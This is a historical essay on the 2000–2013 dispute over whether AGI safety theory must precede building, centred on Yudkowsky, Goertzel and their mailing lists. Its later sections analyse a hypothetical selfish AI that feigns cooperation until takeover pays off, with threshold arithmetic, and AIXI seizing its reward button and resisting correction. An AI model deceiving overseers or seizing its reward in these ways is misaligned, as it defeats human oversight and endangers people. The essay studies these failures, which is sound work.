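# Theory or Code: The Early Dispute over AI Safety Research and Who Should Build AGI

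## The people, mailing lists and terms of the debate

In the early 2000s, a small online community believed that someone would soon build a machine with general intelligence, and that this might be the best or the worst event in human history. Its members disagreed about what to do next. Some held that nobody should build such a machine before having a theory of how to make it safe (the theory-first view). Others held that a useful theory of safety could come only from, or alongside, work on real systems (the build-first view). They also argued, more personally, about who was fit to build such a machine and whether people who had built no AI deserved a hearing on how others should do it.

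The argument began around 2000 on two mailing lists, SL4 and the AGI list. It soon involved a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute, and by 2013 it had reached the Institute's funders and some professional machine-learning researchers.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to learn and solve problems across most domains. A program that could learn chess, then bookkeeping, then organic chemistry, without its programmers redesigning it each time, would be an AGI, while a program built only to play chess would not. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book intended to give the field its name, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) also required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. They admitted that the term "general intelligence" was not fully well-defined and that researchers used it in different ways.

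Friendly AI is a term used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's research fellow, for an AGI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it by behaviour. An AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals is Friendly if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however advanced it later becomes. A Friendly AI running a city's traffic system would direct cars to minimise accidents, and would still protect people after redesigning itself to be far more capable. The standard example of an unfriendly AI is one that is asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) and converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone.

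Yudkowsky added to the definition that a solution cannot rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a solution would fail once the AI grew. By this standard, a safety measure that works on a weak prototype is not yet a solution, and someone who hopes to learn safety from prototypes has to explain why the lesson would carry over to a stronger AI.

A seed AI is an AGI designed to start small and become more capable by rewriting its own code. One might begin with just enough skill to speed up its own search routine, then use the faster search to find a better way of learning, and so on. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, credits him with the term and lists three rivals in the dispute as pursuing the same idea: the Singularity Institute, OpenCog (an open-source project that grew out of Ben Goertzel's work) and Adaptive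 AI (Peter Voss's company).

A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater intelligence, leaving little time to correct mistakes. For example, an AI might match a competent programmer on Monday and outperform every research team on Earth by Friday. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to take this possibility seriously, including self-improvement, the ease of adding hardware, and the speed of transistors compared with neurons.

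People on the lists identified this as a crux early. In an October 2000 email, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) described Goertzel as imagining an AI that grows smarter slowly and still operates inside a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that very rapid growth was more likely or, failing that, that it made sense to "overdesign" for the fast case. The fallback required Goertzel to concede much less, since a builder could think a hard takeoff improbable and still accept the extra precautions. Nearly three years later, in another argument, Goertzel suggested that a key difference between the parties was how quickly they expected events to move.

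### Two lists and an institute

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", a level on Yudkowsky's scale ranking future technologies by how disturbing people find them. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology organisation, published a short notice titled *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, which invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". Level four, the highest, covers the Singularity, which the Singularity Institute defined as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

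Yudkowsky already ran a list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. He launched it in March 1999, and its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), excluded futuristic debate because members were there to pool time, money and influence. SL4, whose first email dates from 6 February 2000, was the place for argument. In a notice of February 2002, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderation and a preference for advanced topics over the basics. Newcomers could use the chat room, which SL4's page described as "sometimes newbie-friendly", with a warning that a helpful stranger there might not know what the Singularity was. The page gave meeting times for Atlanta, where the Institute then had its base, and noted a considerable overlap with the chat rooms for Extropians (an older transhumanist group)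 and for people interested in immortality.

The AGI list, which Goertzel ran, was closer to a workshop for people with their own designs. The two lists shared members and sometimes whole threads. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, posted his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) to both, and a long discussion followed on SL4.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000. Its founders were Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky, who was twenty. The Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave its purpose on tax forms until 2006 as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI. Yudkowsky stated the aim more strongly in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an announcement from about April 2001. He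 wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans. In the meantime, it would analyse the problem and "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

The Singularity Institute was founded to build AI, but it planned to do the theory first. Its director, Emerson (2004), wrote in the Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, that it would start no project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proven that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. He said the design for the AI itself was close to complete, while the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

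The sums were small. Emerson was trying to raise $10,000, plus matching gifts, for what he called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The Institute's largest donation that March and April was $7,000, and its five regular donors together gave $280 a month. Larger donations came later, starting with a drive in the winter of 2005–2006 in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000.

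### Why so few people worked on AGI

Most AI researchers of the time were not trying to build a general intelligence and would have been wary of a colleague who was. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had promised thinking machines, and funding had collapsed twice since then. The work that survived and won grants was on problems with measurable answers. Goertzel and Pennachin called this "narrow AI" and gave chess, medical diagnosis and driving as examples. In their view, it made up most contemporary AI work, while research aimed directly at general intelligence had kept such a low profile that it had no name. They opened the book with a complaint by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

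During the three years they spent on the book, the editors noticed several small conference workshops on "human-level intelligence", a sign that researchers were becoming more open to the subject. But nobody could say how far off the goal was. The most optimistic serious estimates they had heard were five to ten years, and the most pessimistic were centuries.

This marginal position shaped the quarrel over credentials. No university department trained people to build AGI, and no examiner could certify that they were able to. Nobody had a working general intelligence, so the builders could claim experience only with partial systems, and the theorists lacked even that. Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished practical AGI work both from narrow AI and from purely theoretical research that never gets down to the technical details of software. They did print some highly abstract chapters, because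 the ideas seemed likely to lead to such details or fitted closely with other authors' designs. A theory of Friendliness with no system attached would have had to meet one of the same two conditions.

### The participants

Yudkowsky had no formal education beyond the eighth grade and had taught himself AI. He had published a great deal, all of it outside academic journals. "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design document, first appeared in 1998. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a strategy for reaching the Singularity through open-source AI development, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. He later added a note that the Institute's creation had made much of it obsolete. *Creating Friendly AI*, which ran to nearly three hundred pages, followed in 2001. In July 2001 the Institute also launched Flare, a programming language intended for AI work, under another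 developer, Dmitriy Myshkin. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, had written *The Structure of Intelligence* and was chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company that tried to build a thinking machine and sell products based on it. Webmind failed in 2001. He then started Novamente, which combined several AI techniques in one design. He and Cassio Pennachin also applied it to data analysis and to finding patterns in biological data. Goertzel and Yudkowsky began on good terms. They read each other's design documents, and the Institute printed Goertzel's glowing endorsement at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*.

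Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he had written widely used software for visualising weather and other scientific data. His book *Super-Intelligent Machines* came out in 2002. He was an experienced programmer and had published a theory of safe AI, but he was not building an AGI.

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and Goertzel credits him with suggesting the name "artificial general intelligence". He then did a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, the author of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent which no computer can run. Legg therefore had experience on both sides of the dispute, having worked with a large AGI codebase and with the most abstract theory then available. He finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

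Peter Voss, an engineer and software entrepreneur, founded Adaptive AI in 2001 to build an AGI directly. His chapter in Goertzel and Pennachin's book describes the architecture of an "AGI in the making" and includes a section on why direct attempts to build AGI were so rare.

Richard Loosemore, a British cognitive scientist and software developer, persistently criticised the mathematical approach on both lists. In a paper from a 2006 AGI workshop, he argued that intelligence is probably a complex system, meaning that nobody can derive its overall behaviour from its parts in advance. If he is right, proving a system safe before it exists is a mistaken goal as well as a difficult one.

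### Order and fitness

The participants often argued about two questions at once, though answering one does not settle the other. The first was whether a theory of safety must come before building an AGI, and the second was what qualifies a person to theorise about AGI or to build one.

Emerson's bulletin holds back the project until the theory is ready and asks for "the very best" people to carry it out. Goertzel and Pennachin, at roughly the opposite corner, wanted to get on with engineering and hoped their book would draw more researchers and students into it. Other combinations of views on order and fitness are also coherent. Someone could insist that safety rules for aircraft must exist before the first passenger flight and trust only people who have built aircraft to write them. On AGI, that person would agree with Yudkowsky that theory should come first but reject his standing to supply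 it. Someone else could believe that only building teaches safety and, for that reason, want to restrict building to a handful of careful people.

Hibbard does not fit neatly into any camp. He demanded rigorous standards for an AI's values, which sounds theory-first, but he thought it dangerous to rely on the good intentions of any developer, however talented, and wanted elected governments to regulate the work.

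The two questions were easy to confuse. In the October 2000 email about Goertzel, Yudkowsky also said that Minsky had attended his talk on Friendly AI but had got no further than worrying that an AI might wipe out humanity to stop people interfering with its work on a mathematical conjecture. Yudkowsky added that he had "written him off" unless something new turned up. A reader could find that absurd from a self-taught twenty-one-year-old and still have no answer to his argument about order. Even if the argument convinced them, it would not show whether Yudkowsky was the person to act on it.

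### Timeline, 2000–2013

- 6 February 2000: SL4 carries its first email.
- 27 July 2000: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute.
- 15 June 2001: The Institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
- 9 May 2003: Hibbard posts his critique of the Institute's guidelines to SL4 and the AGI list.
- May 2004: The Institute seeks developers for a seed AI but makes the project wait for a theory of Friendliness.
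- December 2005 – February 2006: Thiel matches donations to the Institute up to $100,000.
- 2007: Goertzel and Pennachin publish *Artificial General Intelligence*.
- 2010: Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
- May 2012: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes a long critique of the Institute.
- January 2013: The Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

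## Why Yudkowsky stopped planning to write code

Yudkowsky became the best-known advocate of doing the theory first, but from 1998 until about 2002 he was planning to build a general AI quickly. His reasons for not having started, such as the lack of suitable hardware and a good enough programming language, had little to do with safety. By his own later account, he changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked again at his early designs and decided they would have killed everyone.

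### Plans for a seed AI, 1998–2001

In September 1998 Yudkowsky, still a teenager, posted a half-finished draft of "Coding a Transhuman AI". One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where a Power meant an intelligence far beyond the human level. The design relied on domain modules, which he called "domdules". *The Plan to Singularity* explained that a domdule would let the AI represent one subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent something that meets the goal. For instance, a cash-flow domdule would model payments and flag odd ones, and could then draw on the AI's general skills to plan around them. The most important domdule was for source code. People have a visual cortex but nothing comparable for programs, so Yudkowsky thought an AI with a "codic cortex" could become much better than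 people at programming, including reprogramming itself.

He also drew up a timetable, though he called all its figures wild guesses. He would hand the design of a new programming language to other people and then spend six months to a year on the architecture of a first, simplified AI. He guessed that this AI would do something impressive within two to three years and have a substantial number of users after four, which left six years for the rest of the work before his 2010 deadline.

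Yudkowsky's plan had a deadline because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and AI was supposed to arrive first and prevent this. Once the seed AI showed signs that it could improve itself all the way to superintelligence, the plan was to find it adequate hardware, if necessary by quietly renting a supercomputer for a few days. He wanted committed supporters of the Singularity in senior positions, partly so that they would not hesitate to run the program, though after 2002 he would have thought they were right to hesitate.

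In June 1999 a reader of "Coding a Transhuman AI" asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building the AI. He replied that he had been thinking about it a lot, but first had to make sure there was an internet capable of running the AI and a programming community capable of coding it. He worried that ordinary software no longer needed faster chips, which would leave manufacturers with little reason to make the hardware he wanted. So he was designing a language for programs that get better, not just faster, with more computing power.

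When Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of the design in May 2000, he thought the theory already existed, writing that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

The language became Flare, which the Singularity Institute launched in July 2001 and described as the first "annotative" language (Singularity Institute, 2001). Flare would store both programs and their data as XML, a text format in which anyone can attach a new element to an existing one without breaking what is already there. One program could attach a note to a piece of another program's code, for example that it runs slowly on long lists, and a third program could find the note and act on it. In the KurzweilAI news item *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky said the purpose was to let an AI written in Flare inspect and tinker with its own source code.

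By the middle of 2001, the Institute was no longer willing to delay work on the AI until Flare was ready. The Flare team hoped to write its first line of code that August, and the Institute thought work on the AI would probably begin before the language was ready. In that case, the Institute's programmers would write the prototype in Python and switch to Flare later.

### What *Creating Friendly AI* added

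*Creating Friendly AI* came out a month before Flare and made safety part of the plan for the first time, as a large engineering problem. Yudkowsky told designers to assume that nobody could constrain an advanced AI by force, so everything would depend on what it wanted. He also hoped for an AI that could correct its makers. He wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was.

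Goertzel later briefly described how the design was meant to work. The AI has one top-level goal, Friendliness, and every other goal serves it. For example, the AI keeps itself running only because it expects to help people more that way. Programmers cannot write Friendliness as a set of rules, so they teach it to the AI through interaction and keep the AI off the internet until it has learned enough. When the AI rewrites itself, it judges each change by whether the change makes it more Friendly, which is supposed to preserve the goal.

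In his endorsement at the front of the book, Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years," but he was praising the thinking and did not believe the design would work. Eleven months later, in an essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) described the scheme as "intrinsically unworkable". In his theory of mind, abstract concepts sit at the top of a hierarchy and control the more concrete ones below. Being good to humans is a rather concrete value, so he expected an AI that began with it at the top to displace it as the AI modified itself. He would have started from broader values, such as a respect for life in general. He admitted that his theory was only a hypothesis and that nobody had the mathematics to estimate the chance of failure, but he thought that chance was extremely high, while Yudkowsky seemed to think it was low.

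Yudkowsky did not slow his plans to build a seed AI after writing *Creating Friendly AI*. In August 2001 he sent the SL4 mailing list *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a sequence of steps for building it. (GISAI was "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the Institute's document on AI theory.) First the AI's parts would work separately, and then they would work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, one that the programmers had chosen in advance and debugged until it ran. Next the programmers would code by hand a symbol for "three billiard balls", delete it, and see whether the AI could form it again unaided. Tic-tac-toe was a somewhat later milestone. Eventually the AI would rewrite itself in machine code, and from then on the work would be more like teaching than programming.

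In this sequence, the structure of Friendliness had to be complete by the time the AI wrote its own machine code or showed real creativity in modelling itself, and all of Friendliness should be finished before a hard takeoff. But Yudkowsky did not know when a hard takeoff might begin. He believed he knew how to build many things that would be sufficient for one, but not which of them were necessary, so he could not promise that an AI lacking a particular ability was safe to run. In 2001 he took this as a reason to put the safety features in early. It is also a fairly good reason not to start, and by his own account he reached that conclusion a little over a year later.

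### The argument of the 2008 essay

In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (30 September 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He refused to take comfort from never having had any code to run, because he had fully intended to write and run it.

By then he had known about the problem of Friendly AI for some time, so he also had to explain why knowing about it had not been enough. He said he had never really believed that failure was possible. He had grown up thinking of technological progress as good and, without quite saying so to himself, as indestructible. He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough, the Singularity would come and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He compared himself to a teenager who accepts that car accidents happen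 and still doesn't wear a seat belt.

Yudkowsky had admitted that he might be making a fundamental mistake, but had argued that going ahead was worth the risk. The essay's central point is that he had estimated this risk from the same incomplete understanding that created it: "if you do not know the rules, you cannot model the penalty of ignorance". An aircraft designer who has never heard of metal fatigue will leave it out when calculating the chance that a wing will fail, so the answer will be too low however careful the calculation.

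This does not show that anyone should wait, because what a designer doesn't know could help as well as hurt. The designer might also have underestimated the strength of the metal. Yudkowsky also needed to show that safe designs are very rare among all possible designs, so that whatever a builder has overlooked is far more likely to ruin the result than to rescue it. And he needed the mistake to be impossible to correct afterwards, which is plausible if a bad design gives no warning while the AI is weak. He states in the essay that safe designs are rare but does little to establish it, and a reader who thinks they are common can accept his points about ignorance and still keep building.

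Other builders told Yudkowsky that he could not know their projects would fail. He thought this was like asking how he could be sure that somebody would not win the lottery. He believed the burden of proof was on the person about to act, and that the only rule that could have saved his earlier self was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. Being the most careful project in the field would not have been enough, because the precautions a project needs do not depend on how careful its rivals are. He applied the same reasoning to the worry, which Legg pressed in the comments, that a cautious team would lose to a reckless one.

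Read literally, the rule seems impossible to satisfy, and one commenter asked how Yudkowsky would ever be sure, or whom he would trust to check his work. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, offered a weaker reading. He wrote that a plan its designers *know* has a 1% chance of success counts as a design for Friendly AI, and that they should use it if disaster is otherwise almost certain. The rule excludes a plan whose designers can say only that it might work. Yudkowsky liked this reply so much that he joked about someone channelling him. Nesov's reading makes the rule less extreme but perhaps not much easier to meet, since he also thought that anyone who understood the problem well enough to justify a figure of 1% would probably soon be able to justify one above 99%.

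### Whether the job already had a name

Yudkowsky therefore had to say he was not ready to write code. He claimed this was very hard to admit among people working on AGI, where "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon". He thought they respected people who had code, gave some credit to those who would have it once somebody paid for it, and understood researchers who had given up on general intelligence for the time being to work on narrow AI, but had no category for someone trying to find out what had to be known before coding could begin. He challenged readers to name one other person who intended to build an AGI, admitted that a missing piece of knowledge prevented it, and was looking for that piece. The first comment under the essay asked to see the code, which its writer said was a joke. Some later commenters made the same complaint seriously.

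Goertzel replied that the activity already had an ordinary name, "theoretical AI research", and that a fair proportion of academic AI researchers did it. He thought Yudkowsky's motives were a little unusual, but he saw nothing strange in trying to understand a problem before "messing with code". He valued both theoretical and practical work, although he doubted that theory alone would produce the big breakthroughs. If a practical project such as his own OpenCog made a big breakthrough, he thought, people who had thought hard about the theory would be well placed to advise on the next step.

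Yudkowsky asked in return who was doing theoretical research and also said they were working on AGI. There were plenty of AI theorists, but as far as he could tell, they no longer expected to code an AGI when their research was done.

Goertzel was right about the theoretical work itself, and his reply makes Yudkowsky's position seem much less strange. Yudkowsky's narrower claim was that few people combined theoretical work with an intention to build AGI. That combination was rare in 2008, though not as rare as he suggested. Legg, who was arguing with him on the same page, had completed his thesis on the mathematical theory of general intelligence earlier that year and co-founded DeepMind two years later. The AGI community also had some room for theory, as the abstract chapters in Goertzel and Pennachin's book show. Yudkowsky's remark about status is harder to test. Goertzel was as well placed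 as anyone to contradict it, but he didn't mention status in his reply.

### The essay compared with earlier documents

Yudkowsky wrote the essay from memory about six years after the event, and he was using the story to persuade others, so his account needs checking against what he wrote at the time. The documents up to 2001 support him on the main point. He was planning to build an AI, and in August 2001 he treated Friendliness as something to complete on the way to a running AI. In the comments on the essay, he called this stage an attempt at "low-precision" Friendly AI, which is a fair description of the milestones.

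The same documents make the change look less abrupt than it does in the essay. Yudkowsky had been putting off building the AI since at least 1999 for reasons to do with hardware, volunteers and programming languages. He still had not begun in 2002, when he found a much better reason to wait, one that money and better tools could not remove.

The evidence for the decision is mainly Yudkowsky's own account. In the comments, he wrote that he made it less than four months after finishing "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a long paper on AI design. Another commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence and would offer them his ideas if somebody provided at least a hundred million dollars a year. He wrote that the Institute worked on AI because nobody was funding that work and computers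 kept improving. The message shows that he was willing to discuss alternatives, but he did not mention in it a decision to stop, and the commenter who quoted it could not tell whether he wrote it before or after he changed his mind.

The Institute's later conduct only partly fits the story. It cancelled Flare in 2003, though a small volunteer project can end for many reasons. In 2004 Emerson was making the AI project wait for the theory of Friendliness, much as one would expect from the essay, but he also called the design of the AI itself nearly complete. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky, the research fellow, having concluded about eighteen months earlier that he did not yet know how to do this. Perhaps Yudkowsky had lost confidence in his theory of Friendliness but kept more of it in his theory of intelligence, or perhaps Emerson, as a director trying to raise money, was being optimistic.

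### Mathematics first, then code

In the 2008 comments, Yudkowsky wrote that his past failures had "prevented me from writing code as yet" and had led him to spend a great deal of time on better theories of Friendly AI. In 2011 he gave an interviewer a more specific plan. He would first finish a book on rationality, because he had spent years failing to recruit people who lacked the background to follow his arguments. He would then study mathematics for at least a year before working on the decision theory of agents that can modify themselves.

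Yudkowsky used a story about Gandhi to explain the problem. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want people to die. An AI that chooses its actions by their expected results should likewise refuse to change its own goals. The hope was that a Friendly AI would stay Friendly for this reason, but Yudkowsky could not prove it. He said the standard mathematics of decision-making broke down when an agent could rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting.

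One obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write $\Box P$ for "this system can prove $P$". The theorem holds for any proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic:

$$\text{if the system proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then it proves } P.$$

Now let $P$ be a false statement, such as $0 = 1$. A system that trusted its own proofs would prove "if I can prove that $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$". By Löb's theorem it would then prove that $0 = 1$, so it would be inconsistent. No consistent system of this kind can therefore prove that everything it proves is true. An AI would have reason to seek such a proof when deciding whether to keep its own reasoning or build a successor that reasons the same way, but it could not get one. Yudkowsky joked that such an AI might examine itself and decide to delete its own proof system.

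Yudkowsky expected about 95% of the difficulty to lie in finding the right theorem and relatively little in proving it, but he was not confident in his own training. When the interviewer asked why he wanted to study mathematics, he answered "A sense of inadequacy", and described a colleague who had proved in thirty seconds something Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. Code was still part of the plan. When the decision theory was finished, he said, he would "implement it and run the AI".

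## Whether safety can be learned by building

By early 2003 Yudkowsky thought that nobody would get an AGI's morality right by accident. Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, expected to learn most of what he needed to know about its morality from building it. They argued about this on the AGI list early that year, probably in February, and by May Yudkowsky was referring readers of another mailing list to the discussion.

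The most important idea in the exchange is silent failure, a design error that becomes apparent only once the AI is too powerful to correct. If such errors are common, a builder could run every experiment carefully, get encouraging results each time, and still build an AI that kills everyone.

### What Goertzel was unsure of

Yudkowsky first summarised what he took to be Goertzel's view, that programmers learn about AI morality by raising a young AI, much as the AI learns morality from them. He also took Goertzel to believe that an informal theory is enough to get started and that the really hard part is making an AI work at all.

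Goertzel replied that this was "almost a good summary", but that Yudkowsky still hadn't grasped how uncertain Goertzel was. He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be enough to produce an AGI whose continuing development benefited both humans and AGIs. As the work progressed, people might find that nobody could proceed safely without a systematic theory of AGI morality. He could not yet tell whether such a theory was necessary, or whether anyone knew enough about AGI to formulate one.

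Goertzel expected to settle these questions by experiment. He wrote that he would have to understand AGI considerably better to feel that a theory was necessary, and he thought he could get that understanding only by working with AGI systems. He noted that Legg was more hopeful about learning from mathematics alone. Goertzel thought the mathematics would become really useful only when it developed alongside practical work.

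His second doubt was whether anyone could yet formulate a theory of AGI morality. If nobody could, telling builders to do the theory first would mean telling them to stop, perhaps for decades. So Yudkowsky had to show that a theory was possible as well as necessary. He claimed to have one already, but had not published it.

### The selfish AI

Yudkowsky's reply comes down to this argument:

1. Goertzel is relying on experience to tell him whether he needs a systematic theory.
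2. With some basic errors, the AI behaves just as the programmer expects until it is too late to correct it.
3. If Goertzel has made an error of this kind, his experience will keep telling him that the work is going well.
4. Without a theory, he cannot tell whether he has made such an error or how likely it is that he has.
5. He is therefore not ready to create an AI more intelligent than humans.

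Yudkowsky summarized much of this as the claim that without a systematic theory, you cannot know whether you need one. This is false in general, because people often discover that they need a theory when something goes visibly wrong. Medieval cathedral builders had no theory of structures, and they learned that their rules of thumb were inadequate when vaults fell down. The claim is true only of errors that practice does not reveal, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise.

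To support his argument, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who mistakenly believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest, and that an AI can improve itself at most linearly, by about the same amount each year. The programmer therefore builds an absolutely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation is in its own interest.

While the AI is young, it gets most of its information from the programmer, who punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. Cooperating is the selfish choice in that position, so the AI cooperates. The programmer sees it learning good behaviour for exactly the reasons his theory gave.

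Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to notice both mistakes. A superintelligence has no selfish reason to trade with people if it can turn them into computronium (matter arranged to do as much computing as possible), and its own intelligence is growing much faster than linearly. It also understands deception, which the programmer had to describe to explain why cooperation needs protecting. So it invents a pleasant theory in which humans and AIs trade their way to enormous wealth, and presents this as its current thinking. It knows that the programmer expects nothing cleverer than an Einstein, so it offers to design a better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the solar system into computronium. Yudkowsky expected this to take much less time, but said "a year" because Goertzel disagreed with him about the speed of self-improvement.

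A little arithmetic shows why the programmer gets no warning. Suppose cooperating is worth $c$ to the AI, a successful takeover is worth $g$, and a failed attempt costs it $L$. If an attempt would succeed with probability $p$, a selfish AI cooperates as long as

$$c > pg - (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is, as long as}\quad p < \frac{c+L}{g+L}.$$

With $c = 1$, $g = 1000$ and $L = 10$, the threshold is about 1.1%. The selfish AI attacks above it. Below it, the selfish AI behaves the same way as an AI that sincerely wants to cooperate, so more observations do not help tell them apart.

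Goertzel accepted that this could happen, but said that nothing he had read by Yudkowsky gave even a rough, intuitive estimate of how likely it was. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not prove it formally, because the outcome depends on which mistakes people tend to make. As evidence, he said he could extrapolate every human error about AI morality he had encountered so far to a failure of this type. That is some evidence, but weaker than it sounds, because Yudkowsky chose the errors and did the extrapolating, and someone already convinced that AI projects end in disaster will probably find a path to disaster from most mistakes.

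The example also seems to depend on the AI improving quickly. In the arithmetic above, the AI knows its chance of success exactly. A real AI that improved slowly might spend months or years understanding deception without being good at it. It would try things too early, tell clumsy lies and get caught, so the failure would no longer be silent. Goertzel expected slower growth than Yudkowsky did, so he had more reason to think he would get a warning. This makes the second premise less likely to hold for a slow takeoff than for a fast one, though I don't think it makes the premise false, since a patient AI could keep quiet for years.

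### The AIXI test

Yudkowsky found it frustrating to argue about designs that nobody had fully specified. When he pointed out a flaw in one, its designer could answer that some future feature would deal with it, as he thought Hibbard had done when defending reinforcement learning. He wanted an example on which nobody could do this, and he chose AIXI because its definition fits in one line:

$$\dot y_k := \arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{y_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\bigl[r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

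The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the current step, and $m$ is the last step that AIXI plans for.
- $y_i$ is AIXI's action at step $i$, and $\dot y_k$ is the action it actually takes now.
- $x_i$ is what AIXI perceives at step $i$, which includes a reward, $r(x_i)$.
- $y_{1:m}$ and $x_{1:m}$ are the full sequences of actions and perceptions from step 1 to step $m$. Everything before step $k$ has already happened.
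- $q$ is a computer program that takes in AIXI's actions and produces its perceptions. Each such program is a hypothesis about how the world works.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits.

AIXI considers every program that fits its experience so far and gives shorter programs more weight. A 100-bit program gets $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of a 110-bit program. For each possible action, AIXI adds up the rewards these programs predict, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest weighted total.

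No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. AIXI-tl considers only programs up to a length $l$ that run within a time $t$. An unsigned summary on Hutter's website, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, describes AIXI-tl as provably about as intelligent as any other program of that length, apart from constant factors. Those factors may be enormous, because AIXI-tl has to evaluate all the other programs to find the best one. A limit of 1,000 bits allows far more programs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

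Yudkowsky first claimed that AIXI was less intelligent than its definition suggested. He said there were physically possible problems that humans could easily solve, earning the maximum reward, but that AIXI could not solve even in principle. Goertzel replied that he didn't see this and didn't believe it. Legg guessed that Yudkowsky was thinking of a quiz on Gödel statements, which are mathematical statements that a given consistent proof system cannot prove. Yudkowsky said he was not, and that he would expect AIXI-tl to do far better than people on such a quiz.

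His actual problem was a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If AIXI-tl assigns probability $p$ to its copy cooperating, whatever AIXI-tl does, then its expected score is $3p$ if it cooperates and $1 + 4p$ if it defects, so defecting is better for every value of $p$. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and get 1 point. A person could reason that an exact copy will make the same decision they do, and so cooperate and get 3 points.

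Yudkowsky called the principle behind this the Golden Law. As he explained it that May, you should choose as if you were deciding the output of every sufficiently similar decision process, not only your own.

This problem may be less damaging to AIXI than Yudkowsky claimed. The calculation assumes that AIXI-tl treats its copy's move as independent of its own. But the action rule also allows for a program in which the other player always does whatever AIXI does. That program is short, so it gets a lot of weight, and after a few rounds of matching moves, AIXI-tl might rely on it and cooperate. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for a single round, where AIXI-tl has no history to learn from.

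In the second part of the test, which was about safety, Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to imagine applying his plan for AI morality to AIXI. He asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that the plan would fail silently and wipe out humanity, and Goertzel had not spotted this himself. Yudkowsky said he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it. Goertzel would only have to accept that he was not yet ready to try to create an AI more intelligent than humans, and he could keep working on Novamente.

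The failure is fairly easy to work out from the action rule. Suppose that teachers press a button to reward AIXI whenever it behaves well. AIXI maximises the sum of its rewards, and the rule does not mention the teachers or good behaviour. While the teachers control the button, AIXI behaves well so that they will press it. Once it can seize the button, it has a reason to do so and to stop anyone from taking it back. Training makes AIXI better at predicting what makes the button go down, but does not remove this reason. Hutter accepted that an AI more intelligent than people could manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it, though he thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward signal, because doing so was unlikely to help it survive.

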